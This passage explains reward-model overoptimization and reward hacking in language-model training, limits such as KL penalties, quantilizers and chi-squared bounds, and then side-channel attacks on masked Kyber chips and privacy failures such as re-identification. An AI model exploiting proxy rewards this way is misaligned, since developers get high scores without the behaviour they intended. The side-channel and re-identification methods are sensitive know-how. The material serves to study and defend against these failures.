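Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually limit how far the policy moves from the *base policy*, the model before this training. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that the new policy gives output *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the base policy does. The divergence is zero if the policies match. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Best-of-*N* sampling, a simple way to optimize, draws *N* answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The conventional formula for its divergence from the base policy is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 3.6 nats for *N* = 100.

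The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which dates from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and optimized policies against those proxies. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, their curve for reinforcement learning is

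*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and its training data. By calculus, the curve peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). It returns to its starting level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger reward models and more data made the decline milder.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on preferences. The same formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in win rates.

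The 2022 curves left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of *K*, no policy can gain more than

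*σ* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

over the base policy, where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget *K* limits the gain because reaching far into a normal tail requires a large change of policy. The data limit it because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. A sensible budget therefore grows with log(*pM*).

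Adding data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. If *p* is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. A curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log *M*) when the labels were noisy. For larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured √(log *M*).

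The theory doesn't explain why the gold reward eventually falls, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the reward given the data, and maximizing that estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models fall short of this. The formula gives an upper limit on what the data can support, but it doesn't show when a particular reward model becomes harmful. The value of *p* is also unknown in practice.

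Extrapolating from a curve fitted at low optimization pressure is unsafe. *Embedded Agency* points out that different kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at different levels of optimization. Adversarial failures are especially hard to see early, because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

### What a KL penalty leaves open

KL divergence measures how often and how improbably a policy departs from the base policy, but it doesn't depend on how much reward the departures earn. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy has a heavy tail, a policy can therefore achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

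Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³, for *x* of at least 1. Scores above a million have a probability of 10^−18. A policy that raises this probability to one in 10,000 can increase the average score by more than 100, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.003 nats. If the scores were normal with variance 1, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08.

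If the target is light-tailed, its expected value can't rise much under such a small divergence, so the policy gets an enormous proxy reward while its true value stays close to the base policy's or below. This theorem doesn't assume that target and error are independent. Only the favourable result assumes this, and it also requires that both have light tails and that the target has no upper limit. Under those conditions, relaxing the KL penalty makes the expected target value grow without bound.

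The unfavourable theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow, which may allow real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Once the policy has used the budget, it can make its rare exploits more extreme without adding divergence, while good answers still need a share of whatever remains. A bounded reward limits how extreme these exploits can become, but a bad option can still score at the upper limit.

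They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one (Starling) with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

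This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The result is also puzzling, because light tails and independence together should prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. An earlier version of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) suggests that the errors are probably not independent, since answers that a reward model greatly overrates may also tend to be bad. It adds that the reward models used for the 2022 curves may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

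### Limits that come with a guarantee

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search without depending on the tails. It starts from a base distribution over actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks the actions by proxy score, and draws at random from the top fraction *q*. Under the closed-form definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no action receives more than 1/*q* times its base probability. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, or 100 times at *q* = 0.01.

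In the earlier example of a million plans, the plan with the highest score is worth −100. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random among the top 10,000, so it has one chance in 10,000 of choosing the bad plan. If the other plans have values evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the quantilizer's expected value is about 0.985. The designer doesn't need to know which plan is bad. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

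The bound is only as good as the base distribution. If actions drawn from that distribution cause a disaster 2% of the time, a factor of 100 allows certain disaster. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from. The factor can also compound when a quantilizer chooses each step of a plan separately, making a harmful pair of steps up to 10,000 times as likely.

A KL limit is much weaker protection against rare disasters. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats from the base distribution, but other policies with the same divergence can behave very differently. Chi-squared divergence lies between the two. It averages the ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) itself, minus 1, where KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm, so it penalizes large increases in probability far more heavily. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-billion disaster could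 become under each limit:

| Limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely as before | 0.0000001 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | about 0.0003 |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | about 0.25 |

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use chi-squared divergence to guarantee improvement as well as limit harm. They measure the correlation *r* between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They compare policies by how often they visit each state and action, not just by their action probabilities, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In their traffic example, the reward-hacking policy stops indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

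Let *g* be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and let *χ*² be the chi-squared divergence between their visit counts. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(*g* − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)) / *r*

With *r* = 0.8, *g* = 2 and *χ*² = 5, the guaranteed gain is about 0.82. With *χ*² = 20, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The result holds for dependent and heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite.

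Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy. Their bound is

*r* *g* − √(1 − *r*²) √(*χ*² − *g*²)

which guarantees a gain of 1.0 in the first example instead of 0.82. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the earlier method. Neither guarantee covers actions that the reference policy never takes, since the correlation places no constraint on their true reward.

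Both bounds also depend on *r*, which people have to estimate from samples. Over the million plans, the true correlation is about 0.94. A tester who checks 10,000 random plans will probably miss the bad one and estimate *r* as exactly 1. The penalty then disappears from both formulas, and the optimizer can choose the bad plan.

Another approach is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. This suggests that a decline is common but not inevitable, though the figure isn't an estimate for real systems.

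In their explanation, each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and the achievable visit counts form a solid with flat faces. Training moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along that face. Each new face can turn the path further from the proxy's direction, until a step that raises the proxy lowers the true reward.

Suppose the designers know that the proxy and true reward point at most 30 degrees apart. Any training step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is then within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, so it can't reduce the true reward. Training stops before the first step that exceeds 60 degrees. This rule prevented a decline in all of Karwowski and colleagues' tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. The loss occurs because training has to stop as soon as any true reward within 30 degrees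 of the proxy might fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. The guarantee doesn't hold if the real angle is more than 30 degrees.

### Crude objectives and very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe when an agent optimizes it fully. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. They use two kinds of ignorance as reference points. A robot with a random policy falls over and does little harm, whereas a very capable robot that maximizes a random objective may rearrange the world into something worthless. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

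Their first theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, in bits:

bits ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and one with probability slightly above the value of maximizing a random objective. Roughly, *D* reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome, and 1/*p* reflects how many safe outcomes the proxy must identify before one of them is likely to be achievable.

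If the two coins have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would provide far too little information. But a proxy built on a pretrained language model can also use information about people's preferences from human writing.

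Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for a coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify. But *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one fully. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. Safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare to justify the larger figure.

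The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same reward. They argue that the requirement would remain huge because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances, which is a strong assumption. If the outcomes in a group of a billion were instead achievable independently, each with probability one in a billion, the agent could achieve at least one about 63% of the time. The factor 1/*p* would fall from a billion to about 1.6. Broad categories such as "the power stays on" may well be achievable in most circumstances, so the requirement depends heavily on how well a proxy generalizes.

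The result also assumes that true reward is independent of which outcomes are achievable, and that the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continued feedback to reduce the burden. Their theorem is therefore a good argument against giving a fixed, crude objective to an extremely capable optimizer, but it doesn't establish that every practical objective would be catastrophic.

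They also prove that a crude proxy can be useful to a constrained agent. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit, optimized at some level of pressure, does better than the best policy chosen without information. The only substantial condition is that, among the policies that look equally good beforehand, some sometimes turn out better than others. Under very light pressure, the change in true value is proportional to the covariance between proxy and true value across those policies, so any positive covariance helps at first, whatever happens under stronger pressure. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which could be tiny, or a way to find the right pressure.

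### The price of a weaker optimizer

Every limit on optimization also excludes good options. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes a one-in-a-billion disaster at most 100 times as likely, but the same cap applies to a one-in-a-billion discovery. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects general limits on optimization for this reason, predicting that they would reduce performance significantly and bring too little benefit to justify the loss. It is more favourable to limiting how far into the future training optimizes, which discourages multi-step exploits without weakening short-term performance.

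Maier, Maier and David (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system's objective in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. They are right that the available estimates depend on things developers seldom know, such as the tail of the proxy's error distribution or the angle between the proxy and true rewards. But without that knowledge, it is also hard to set the limit. Developers can use a quantilizer without locating the breaking point, but somebody still has to vouch for the base distribution and decide how much extra risk to accept.

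Limiting the optimizer is the better choice when the designers control it, the base policy is already safe, and good options are fairly common among its outputs. Picking the best of 16 drafts from a competent language model meets these conditions. The divergence from the base policy is about 1.8 nats, no draft becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under that policy, and accepting a slightly worse draft is much easier than defining good writing exactly. Limiting the optimizer is a poor choice for finding a cancer cure that no existing policy would propose, because a limit loose enough to allow the cure may also allow a disaster.

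## Replacing zero correlation with full independence

The engineers in Wentworth's radio example can't limit how hard an adversary analyses the leak, so they need a criterion that holds against any analysis.

Let *S* be the secret and *L* the leak. Their correlation is

corr(*S*, *L*) = E[(*S* − *μ*_S)(*L* − *μ*_L)] / (*σ*_S *σ*_L)

where E means the average over many runs, and *μ* and *σ* are the means and standard deviations. If the secret is a single bit, zero correlation only means that the leak has the same average whether the bit is 0 or 1.

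Engineers could also compare higher moments. The *k*th central moment of the leak is E[(*L* − *μ*_L)^*k*]. It is the variance for *k* = 2, and it measures lopsidedness for *k* = 3 and how much weight lies far from the mean for *k* = 4.

Suppose a device encodes a one-bit secret in four bits. It picks three by coin toss and chooses the fourth so that the number of ones is even if the secret is 0 and odd if it is 1. The device leaks the number of ones.

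| Secret | Leaked sum (probability) | Mean | Variance | Third central moment | Fourth central moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (1/8), 2 (3/4), 4 (1/8) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 (1/2), 3 (1/2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A test of the mean, variance and third moment detects no leak, but a single reading reveals the whole secret, because an odd sum means 1 and an even sum means 0. Testing the fourth moment as well would catch this device, but not one that uses five bits. With *n* bits, all the moments below the *n*th agree and the *n*th differs by *n*!/2^(*n*−1), so for any finite list of moments the engineers test, some device passes and still leaks the whole secret.

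Mutual information compares the whole distributions:

*I*(*S*; *L*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *l*) log₂ [ *P*(*s*, *l*) / (*P*(*s*) *P*(*l*)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of a secret and a leak. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of *S* and *L* and the one they would have if they were independent, so it is zero only if *P*(*s*, *l*) = *P*(*s*)*P*(*l*) for every pair. In the four-bit device, each sum that can occur is compatible with only one secret. If both secrets are equally likely, the ratio in the brackets is always 2, its logarithm is 1, and the mutual information is one bit.

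### Why no computation recovers the secret

Suppose the adversary runs some program on the leak, perhaps with random numbers of its own, and gets a guess *G*. The *data-processing inequality* states that

*I*(*S*; *G*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *L*)

To prove it, write the information that *L* and *G* together give about *S* in two ways:

*I*(*S*; *L*) + *I*(*S*; *G* | *L*) = *I*(*S*; *G*) + *I*(*S*; *L* | *G*)

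Here *I*(*S*; *G* | *L*) is the information *G* adds about *S* once *L* is known. It is zero because the program uses only *L* and its own random numbers. The last term can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

If the leak is fully independent of the secret, the proof is even shorter. The probability of guess *g* when the secret is *s* is the sum of *P*(*l* | *s*)*P*(*g* | *l*) over all leaks *l*. Independence means that *P*(*l* | *s*) equals *P*(*l*), so the probability of each guess is the same whatever the secret is. Neither proof depends on how the program works or how long it runs.

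Unlike independence, zero correlation can be lost when one of the variables is transformed. In the earlier example of a leak with a random sign, squaring the leak raises its correlation with the secret from 0 to 1.

### Perfect secrecy and what it costs

Edgar Allan Poe, an amateur cryptographer, wrote in 1841 that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". Wentworth finds the same pessimism about proxies. In his cryptography lecture notes, *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Reyzin quotes Poe as an example of the popular view and then shows that it is wrong. He points out that an example can demonstrate an attack but not security, so one has to define security and prove that a cipher has it.

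The definition comes from Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if, for every message *m* and every ciphertext *c*,

*P*(*m* | *c*) = *P*(*m*)

An eavesdropper who thought there was a 30% chance that the message was "attack" still thinks so after intercepting the ciphertext. In other words, message and ciphertext have zero mutual information. Shannon also proved that this is equivalent to a different-looking condition, that every message produces a given ciphertext with the same probability. Reyzin is somewhat reassured that the definition is right because two formulations that both seem natural agree. Wentworth looks for similar evidence when he asks whether a formulation is a True Name.

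Even under this definition, the enemy learns that somebody sent a message, as Shannon conceded. He suggested enciphering a blank when there was nothing to say. Juergensen and Robbins argue more broadly in *Towards Foundations of Cryptography* that none of the formal definitions they examined fully captures the intuitive notion of perfect secrecy.

The one-time pad meets the definition. The sender combines each bit of the message with the corresponding bit of a random key by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. For a message of *n* bits there are 2^*n* equally likely keys, and exactly one turns a given message into a given ciphertext. Every ciphertext therefore has probability 1/2^*n*, whatever the message is.

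Perfect secrecy requires a long key. After the eavesdropper sees a ciphertext, every message must still be possible. Each key decrypts the ciphertext to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. Sending a gigabyte of arbitrary data in perfect secrecy therefore takes a gigabyte of key, which the two parties have to share in advance and can use only once. Most practical ciphers use short keys and are designed to keep messages secret only from adversaries with limited computing power.

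Reusing the key breaks the guarantee, because it cancels out:

(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

Each ciphertext is still independent of its own message, but the two ciphertexts together are not independent of the pair of messages. This follows from the length bound, since the pair is in effect one 2*n*-bit message encrypted with an *n*-bit key.

This happened to Soviet intelligence during the Second World War. A declassified NSA account of Venona, the American project to read its telegrams, records that the maker of the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. In October 1943, Richard Hallock's team found signs that keys had repeated. A year later, Genevieve Feinstein worked out that the Soviets were sending some groups of key unencrypted, so two messages with the same group in the same position shared a key. Hatch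 (2022) explains in *Venona* that the Soviets had distributed the duplicates so that their own users never saw the repetition.

Hatch adds that finding two messages with the same key still did not ensure that analysts could read them. If *m*₂ were a string of random digits, *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂ would hide *m*₁ as well as a fresh pad would. Analysts need at least one message to be partly predictable, but the Soviets had encoded their messages before applying the pad. The Americans eventually read many of them, and CIA's *Venona* puts the number of released messages at about 2,900. Their success did not contradict the theorem, which does not cover reused pads.

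### Splitting a secret into shares

Chip designers face a version of Wentworth's radio problem. A chip draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it handles, and in *power analysis* an adversary records this as the chip computes. Each recording is called a *trace*. Designers can't make the power supply independent of everything the chip does, so many of them use *masking*, which splits each secret value *x* into random shares:

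*x* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*_(*d*+1)

This is masking of order *d*. On every run, the chip draws *d* of the shares at random and calculates the last one so that all *d* + 1 together determine *x*. Any *d* of the shares are then fully independent of *x*, for the same reason that a one-time pad works. The device that leaked the sum of four bits used third-order masking.

The chip also has to compute with the shares without ever putting them back together. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, in *Private Circuits* (2003), show how to do this for any circuit and prove that it is secure. In their *probing model*, the adversary can read any *t* wires in a clock cycle. They split every bit into 2*t* + 1 shares. To apply NOT, the circuit flips one share. AND is harder, because *a* AND *b* is the XOR of all the products *a*_i *b*_j, and combining these carelessly would put something revealing on a wire. For each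 pair of shares *i* < *j*, the circuit therefore draws a fresh random bit *z*_ij and computes

*z*_ji = (*z*_ij ⊕ *a*_i *b*_j) ⊕ *a*_j *b*_i

The brackets matter because combining the two products first would put *a*_i *b*_j ⊕ *a*_j *b*_i on a wire with no random bit to hide it.

Their proof shows that, for any *t* wires, someone who cannot see inside the circuit could produce fake readings with exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The readings therefore reveal nothing that the circuit's ordinary inputs and outputs don't already reveal. The protected circuit is larger by a factor that grows with *t*². For *t* = 3, each AND gate needs 49 products and 21 fresh random bits.

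Ishai and colleagues wanted a defence that depends only on how much information leaks, because designers kept failing to foresee new ways it could leak. They limited the adversary to reading *t* wires, since security against an adversary who reads every wire is impossible in general. The criterion is therefore exact, but it covers only this restricted adversary.

A power trace doesn't fit this restriction because it is closer to a noisy sum over all the wires. Without noise, one reading of the four-bit device reveals the secret despite the masking. Masking helps against power analysis only when there is noise, a case Chari and colleagues had already studied in a model where the adversary gets a noisy view of the whole circuit.

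In the four-bit device, noise protects the masked bit much more than it would protect an unmasked one. Suppose each reading includes independent normal noise with a large standard deviation *σ*, and the adversary averages over many runs with the same secret. The mean, variance and third moment are still useless to the adversary. The fourth moments still differ by 3, but the fourth power of a single deviation now has a standard deviation of about 10*σ*⁴, so the number of readings needed grows as *σ*⁸. For an unmasked bit, it grows as *σ*². Doubling the noise therefore multiplies the number of readings needed by 256 for the masked bit and by 4 for the unmasked one.

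Glitches cause a different problem. The probing model gives each wire one value per clock cycle, but signals reach a real gate at slightly different times, and its output can switch more than once before it settles. In a two-share version of the AND circuit, suppose the wire for the random bit *z*₁₂ rests at 0 until that bit arrives. If it arrives last, the output wire briefly carries *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁, the value that the brackets were there to avoid. This is always 0 if *a* and *b* are both 0, and otherwise it is 1 half the time. One wire therefore reveals something about the secrets, although the proof is correct for the settled values. Designers can add registers that hold signals until all are ready, or prove independence for the temporary values too.

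### Attacks on masked chips

Published attacks on Kyber give an idea of how well masking works in practice. Kyber, also called ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on encryption keys. The US standards institute NIST chose it because it should resist quantum computers.

Ledger Donjon's *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* reports an attack that used electromagnetic measurements against first-order masking, with two shares, on an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. The average signal at each moment in the recordings was unrelated to the secret, so the masking worked as its designers intended. But each share leaked its value at a different moment, and the product of the two signals depended on the secret.

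To see why, suppose the secret is one bit and the signals are its shares, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each share averages ½ whatever the secret is. But the product (*x*₁ − ½)(*x*₂ − ½) is ¼ when the secret is 0, because the shares match, and −¼ when the secret is 1, because they differ.

Kyber's shares are numbers modulo 3,329, so the relationship is more complicated. The team first tried to predict the product from the number of ones in the unmasked value, as they had for an unprotected chip, and found no signal where the secret was leaking. An engineer who had run only that test might have declared the chip safe. With the right prediction, the correct value of one secret coefficient ranked first among the 3,329 candidates after about 200 traces, compared with 40 traces for the full attack on an unprotected version. The 200 traces don't include the 100,000 runs the team recorded to find where the shares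 leaked. Ledger Donjon gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

In *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner attacked implementations with up to six shares on the same type of processor. For each masking order, they trained neural networks on 30,000 power traces from the device under attack. They tried to recover the 256-bit message from which Kyber derives the session key. Each attempt used four traces, with the message shifted so that every bit passed through the positions that leaked most.

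| Masking order | Shares | Bits recovered correctly | Whole messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.8% | 69% |
| 3 | 4 | 99.6% | 40% |
| 4 | 5 | 98.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 6 | 98.0% | 0.56% |

The 0.56% success rate makes the defence look stronger than it was, because the network got 98% of the bits right and an attempt counted as a success only if all 256 were correct. When Dubrova and colleagues repeated the measurement five times, for 20 traces in all, and took a majority vote on each bit, they recovered 87% of the messages. They suspect that the masking helped the attack, because fresh random shares on each run make the errors more independent, and a majority vote works best on independent errors.

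No publicly available version of Kyber had masking of such a high order, so the researchers extended the one procedure they attacked and left the rest unchanged. The result therefore tests that procedure, not a finished product. The procedure is also an easy target because it turns each bit of a share into a word of all zeros or all ones, and the two draw noticeably different amounts of power. With so little noise relative to the signal, extra shares add much less protection than the *σ*⁸ calculation would suggest.

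Better engineering reduces the leak but may not stop the attack. In *A Side-Channel Attack on a Bitsliced Higher-Order Masked CRYSTALS-Kyber Implementation*, Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova studied another masked version of Kyber-768, in which each instruction handles many bits at once. It leaked much less at the points earlier attacks had used, but they found two new points where it leaked. Against its first-order masking, they recovered the long-term secret key from 18 traces with probability 0.94, after training on five other devices. They also demonstrated attacks on its second- and third-order masking.

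These attacks don't count against independence as a criterion, because none of the chips met it for the data the adversary recorded. The designers had made any *d* shares independent of the secret, but the adversary recorded all *d* + 1. The networks weren't given a method for combining six shares, but they could learn one because the traces contained information about the secret. If the full traces had been independent of the secret, no amount of training would have helped.

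### Signals that are harmless only separately

One objection in the discussion of Wentworth's post uses the same idea. Suppose a device's radio leak *R* is a random bit and its power use *W* is also a bit, with

key = *R* ⊕ *W*

If the key is also random, any two of these three bits are independent. The radio leak and the power use each have zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who measures both can calculate the key.

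The objection is right that checking each signal separately against the key isn't enough. The criterion has to cover everything the adversary sees, taken together:

*I*(key; *R*, *W*) = 0

In the example, this quantity is one bit. "Everything" includes earlier readings and anything the adversary already knew, so it also includes the second ciphertext under a reused pad.

However, the objection doesn't defeat the criterion that Wentworth stated. He asked for zero mutual information between the radio leak and whatever signals pass around *inside* the system, and the power use reflects those signals. If the condition treats them jointly, it rules the example out, because the key and the power use together determine the radio leak. The general argument takes one line:

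*I*(*R*; key, *W*) = *I*(*R*; *W*) + *I*(*R*; key | *W*)

If the left side is zero, both terms on the right are zero, since neither can be negative. The radio leak then reveals nothing more about the key, even to an adversary who has measured the power use perfectly. The power use may still reveal the key by itself, but shielding the radio can't prevent that.

The joint condition is more useful to somebody designing one part of a device. If the radio leak is independent of all the internal signals together, the designer of the shielding doesn't need to know which of them the adversary can observe by other means. The weaker condition, independence from the key alone, does not give this protection.

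### How small a leak is small enough

Another objection is that real devices never have exactly zero mutual information, and that nobody could confirm it if they did. If two fair coins are each tossed three times and both come up heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from those frequencies is about 0.92 bits, even though the coins are independent. More tosses would bring the estimate closer to zero but couldn't prove that the true value is zero.

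This is a good argument against certifying a device by sampling alone. Engineers can instead bound the leak by design, just as programmers can write loops that are certain to end even though no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Suppose a shield weakens the radio signal until its power is at most a fraction *r* of the noise power at the receiver. If the noise is normal and independent of the signal, each sample carries at most

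½ log₂(1 + *r*) bits

whatever the signal encodes. For a limit of one millionth of a bit, *r* has to be about 1.4 millionths. Nobody needs to estimate the signal's distribution to use this bound. It does assume a minimum amount of noise, and an adversary who brings a better antenna closer to the device may get below it.

The data-processing inequality applies to small leaks as well as to zero, so no program can turn a millionth of a bit into more. If the secret is one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the leak is at most *ε* bits, a guess is right with probability at most

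½ + √(*ε* ln 2 / 2)

For *ε* = 10⁻⁶ this is about 50.06%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

But small leaks add up over repeated readings. If the noise in each reading is independent, a million readings can leak at most a million times as much as one, which here is one bit, the whole secret. The threat is realistic because a majority vote can recover the secret. If each reading is right 50.0589% of the time, about the most that the limit allows, a majority vote over a million readings is right about 88% of the time, and a vote over ten million is almost always right.

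A tolerance on a leak is therefore meaningless without a limit on the number of readings. To keep an adversary's guesses right at most 50.06% of the time after a million readings, the engineers would have to reduce the leak to 10⁻¹² bits per reading. Alternatively, they could have the device change its secret more often. With a new, independent secret every thousand readings, the total leak about each one stays below a thousandth of a bit, and a guess is right at most 51.9% of the time. Adding up the leaks like this isn't valid when the noise in the readings is related. In the radio and power example, each signal alone leaks zero bits, but together they leak one.

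Mutual information is also an average, which matters more for longer secrets. Suppose a device broadcasts its entire 256-bit key in one out of every 256 million readings and transmits nothing in the rest. Its average leak is 256 bits divided by 256 million, or one millionth of a bit per reading. This equals the average leak for the one-bit secret above, but here a single reading can reveal the whole key. An engineer who can't accept even a rare disclosure has to limit both the average leak and the amount that any possible reading could reveal.

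## Relaxing independence when the output must be useful

The engineers in the radio example could demand full independence because nobody needed the leak. A statistics office publishes data about people to inform the public, so its output has to depend on the data, but the office also wants to protect each person the data describe.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to such a database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. This requirement is close to independence. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet it in general.

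Her example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose Gross's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women by nationality. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. Without the database, the tip reveals little. The attack works whether or not Gross is in the database.

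The general proof, which Dwork worked out with Moni Naor, uses the database as a cipher key. Let *y* be a private fact written as a string of bits, and let *w* be the answers that a user gets from the database. If the database is useful, the user couldn't have predicted all of *w*. Somebody who knows both *y* and *w* can distil the unpredictable part of *w* into a string *r* of nearly random bits, as long as *y*, and pass on the tip

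*z* = *y* ⊕ *r*

along with instructions for computing *r* from *w*. To somebody without the database, *r* acts as a one-time pad, so the tip reveals almost nothing about *y*. A user of the database can compute *r* and recover *y*. Noise in the answers doesn't prevent this if they stay roughly right, because some methods extract the same *r* from slightly different versions of *w*. The proof assumes that *w* contains enough unpredictable information to hide *y*, even from somebody who already knows *y*.

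The tip in the general proof is contrived, since its writer must already know the secret. But the height example needs only an ordinary remark, and similar cases are common. Dalenius's demand fails because it counts learning about the world as a breach of privacy. By his standard, a medical study that links smoking to cancer breaches the privacy of every known smoker.

Encryption avoids the problem because only the recipient has the key, so a ciphertext can be useful to the recipient without being useful to an eavesdropper. Dwork points out that no key separates a database's users from its adversaries, because they are the same people.

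### From removing names to differential privacy

For a long time, data publishers protected people's privacy mainly by removing names and other obvious identifiers. NIST (2023), in draft guidelines on privacy, recounts how Latanya Sweeney showed in 1997 that this wasn't enough. She matched gender, zip code and birth date from public voter registration data to a medical database without names, and identified patients including William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. She also found that these three details single out 87% of the US population.

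One repair was *k-anonymity*. The publisher lists the attributes that an adversary might know, then blurs or removes values until every combination of them in the table is shared by at least *k* records. With *k* = 5, Weld's details would have matched at least five patients. But if all five have the same diagnosis, the adversary still learns Weld's. Combining separate releases can also reveal a diagnosis. Suppose a man's details match three patients in one hospital's table, with flu, asthma and diabetes, and three in another's, with gout, diabetes and a broken arm. Anyone who knows that he visited both hospitals for the same condition learns that he has diabetes.

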